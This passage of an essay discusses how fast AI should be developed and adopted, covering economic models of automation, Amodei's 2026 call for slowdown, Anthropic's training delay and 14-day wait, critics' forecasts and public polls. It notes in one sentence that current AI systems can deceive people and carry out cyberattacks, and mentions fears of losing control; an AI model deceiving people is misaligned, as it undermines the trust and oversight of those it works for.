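They also find that faster technological progress can be a reason for slower adoption. If a disaster would do a lot of damage, and the damage grows with the technology's productivity, an economy that adopts a rapidly improving technology will soon have much more to lose. Firms adopt it too quickly when they don't pay for all the damage they might cause. One rule for every sector helps but is generally not enough, because a disaster would be worse in some sectors than in others.

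The case for slow adoption is weaker if people learn about the dangers mainly by using the technology, since slow adoption would then slow learning too. And the model is about disasters, while most of the adjustment problems described so far would arise even if AI worked exactly as intended.

Martin Beraja and Nathan Zorzi study that kind of cost in *Inefficient Automation*. They assume displaced workers need time to move into new jobs and can't borrow much in the meantime. Suppose automation costs a worker 100 now and raises her income by 120 in five years. At an interest rate of 3%, that 120 is worth about 104 today, so she gains by a firm's usual calculation. But if she has no savings and can't pay her rent, 100 now may matter far more to her than 120 later.

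Beraja and Zorzi find that, for this reason, firms automate too fast even by the standards of a government that doesn't care about reducing inequality. In a version of the model with realistic numbers, automation should be considerably slower than firms would choose. A tax that slowed it during the transition would raise welfare by about 4%, and slowing it would still help if the government also provided generous social insurance.

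This argument assumes that workers will eventually move. In the computer era, most older workers didn't, and employment shifted mainly as younger people started work. João Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles (2022) consider workers in routine jobs who can no longer change occupation, and also favour a tax on robots, but only until those workers retire. In either case, a government would have to decide what counts as automation, which is harder for software that helps an accountant than for a robot that replaces a welder. A tax in only one country could also push the work abroad.

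### Amodei's extra year or two

The public argument about pace in 2026 was mostly about how fast companies should develop AI, and much less about how fast everyone else should adopt it. In January, Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, was untenable because others would build it anyway. He wanted limited rules while people found out whether there was evidence for stronger ones. In May, his colleague Jack Clark wrote in *Import AI 458* (2026) that an elegant slowdown would probably be good if it were possible, but he expected companies and countries to keep racing without global coordination.

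By September Amodei was arguing that companies must slow down. He believed that "an extra year or two" before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He had not supported the 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause, because he didn't think researchers could have used the time well. AI systems were then so limited, he wrote, that studying them to make later ones safe would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current systems can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can learn much more from them. As in Arrow and Fisher's argument, the value of waiting depends on what people would learn.

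An extra year or two could matter a lot for safety research but would do little for slow institutions. In the two-clock model, where an institution needs about fifteen years to adapt, lengthening a technological transition from ten years to twelve reduces the gap at the end only from 0.73 to 0.69. The extra time would help more if a legislature used it to prepare before the change began, but the model doesn't include such preparation.

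*Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*, in The Indian Express, reports that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, supported the September proposal. Governments were less enthusiastic. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the blogger Alberto reports that President Trump said "whoever wins AI wins" and that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI development. Other critics worried that tighter rules would restrict competition and give established companies more influence over industry standards, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security*.

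These objections need different answers. A rule that applied only to the largest developers might protect competition. Addressing Trump's concern about China would require either a large American lead or an agreement with China that both governments could check.

### Six weeks and fourteen days

On 30 November Anthropic announced two small delays. It postponed the start of its next model's initial training by at least six weeks, from November to January. As an experiment, it also promised to wait 14 days after training any new model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable AI. Amodei proposed a law requiring every leading company to observe such a wait, starting at perhaps 60 to 90 days.

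A six-week delay is long compared with the gaps between competitors, but short compared with the time saved by recent acceleration. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports Amodei's view that the leading American companies are usually within a few months of each other and that their lead over Chinese developers seldom exceeds six to twelve months. It also reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, progress that used to take a year takes six months, and a six-week delay uses up about a quarter of the time saved.

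The effect on dangerous capabilities could be smaller still, because Anthropic's researchers will keep working during the delay. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports median forecasts from a model built by the AI Futures Project. The six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. A 14-day wait for every new model would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone it by about two months. These forecasts have wide uncertainty, and Lifland thinks the figure for the training delay is slightly too low.

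Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, much longer than the American lead over China. He therefore wants an immediate pause, followed by negotiations for an international agreement. If those failed, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to China. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares the industry to a car travelling at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He first thought Amodei wanted to slow to 50, but revised that to 85 after reading about the 14 days.

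Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go further. In September they introduced a bill that would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until Congress passes comprehensive rules. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) also quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who liked most of Amodei's proposals but doubted that Anthropic would lobby for them. He said the company had so far supported only one federal bill, which contained none of the proposals.

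Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, and gives three reasons: authoritarian states might get ahead, AI has great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. An agreement that bound every country would remove only the first reason. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, therefore asks him whether he would support a pause that included everyone. The answer would show how much of the disagreement is about China and how much is about the downsides of delay.

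Altman's position has moved closer to the worry about unequal acceleration. In 2025 he expected rapid progress to feel manageable. On 30 November 2026 he called for limits on how much smarter than people AI may become, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). The limits could loosen as safety improves and as "human capabilities grow", which would tie the pace of AI partly to the pace at which people can develop. His main reason was that people might lose control of systems they can't understand, and he said society would have to decide how large the gap in intelligence may be.

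### What the public wants

Most Americans also think AI is developing too fast. In a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 64% said so, while 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans said the pace was too fast. Labow (*Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026) reports that eight in ten wanted the government to prioritise protecting workers and keeping AI under human control. Only about half gave the same priority to promoting technological innovation.

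Bostrom's reasoning implies that older people should be in the greatest hurry, because they are the most likely to die before a cure arrives. The poll partly fits this, since people under 30 were more concerned than people over 60. But young people also have more of their careers ahead of them, so the pattern doesn't show that anyone was thinking about cures.

The poll asked about AI in general. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the reporters that he could imagine self-driving trucks on his motorway day and night. He could want those trucks to come later and still want a cancer drug as soon as possible, but his answer would show only that he thought AI was moving too fast. A more useful poll would name a particular use of AI and the consequences of delaying it. It could ask one group about delaying a cancer drug by a year and another about delaying self-driving trucks by a year.

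### Could the cures come first?

Theusch's case suggests choosing a different pace for each field. Suppose delaying a set of cures by a year does 16 units of harm and A is 100, while delaying the automation of a set of jobs by a year does 4 units of harm and A is 1,600. The best durations are two and a half years for the cures and twenty years for the jobs, for a total harm of 240 units. If both changes had to happen at the same pace, the best duration would be about nine years, and the total harm would rise to about 369 units.

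Governments already have some tools for speeding up some kinds of progress while slowing others. They can pay for drug trials, hire more staff to review the results and approve good treatments quickly, while taxing automation or limiting it in particular jobs. Some rules for AI companies also distinguish between uses. Anthropic has promised not to use a new model to develop more capable AI during its 14-day wait, but the promise doesn't prevent a biologist from using the same model to look for drugs. A general slowdown in training delays both AI development and drug research.

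However, the fields overlap. A system that can plan experiments can probably also do much of a laboratory technician's job, and automation could make new drugs cheaper to produce. Reducing poverty is even harder to separate from automation than improving medicine is, because poor countries grow richer mainly by producing more per worker, and machines are one of the main ways to do that. If rich countries slowed automation at home but shared the technology freely abroad, poor countries might still benefit, but rich countries' exporters would object. A slower economy would also bring in less tax revenue to pay the pensions of people who live longer because of the cures.

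Early cures would also reduce the harm from delaying everything else. In the simplified version of Bostrom's model, with a starting risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year, the best delay before launching superintelligence is about nine years. If medicine had already cut the ordinary risk of death from 1 in 40 a year to 1 in 200, it would be about 24 years. But this works only if AI well short of superintelligence can find the cures. Amodei's medical forecast assumes systems smarter than Nobel laureates in most fields, which might also be able to replace truck drivers.
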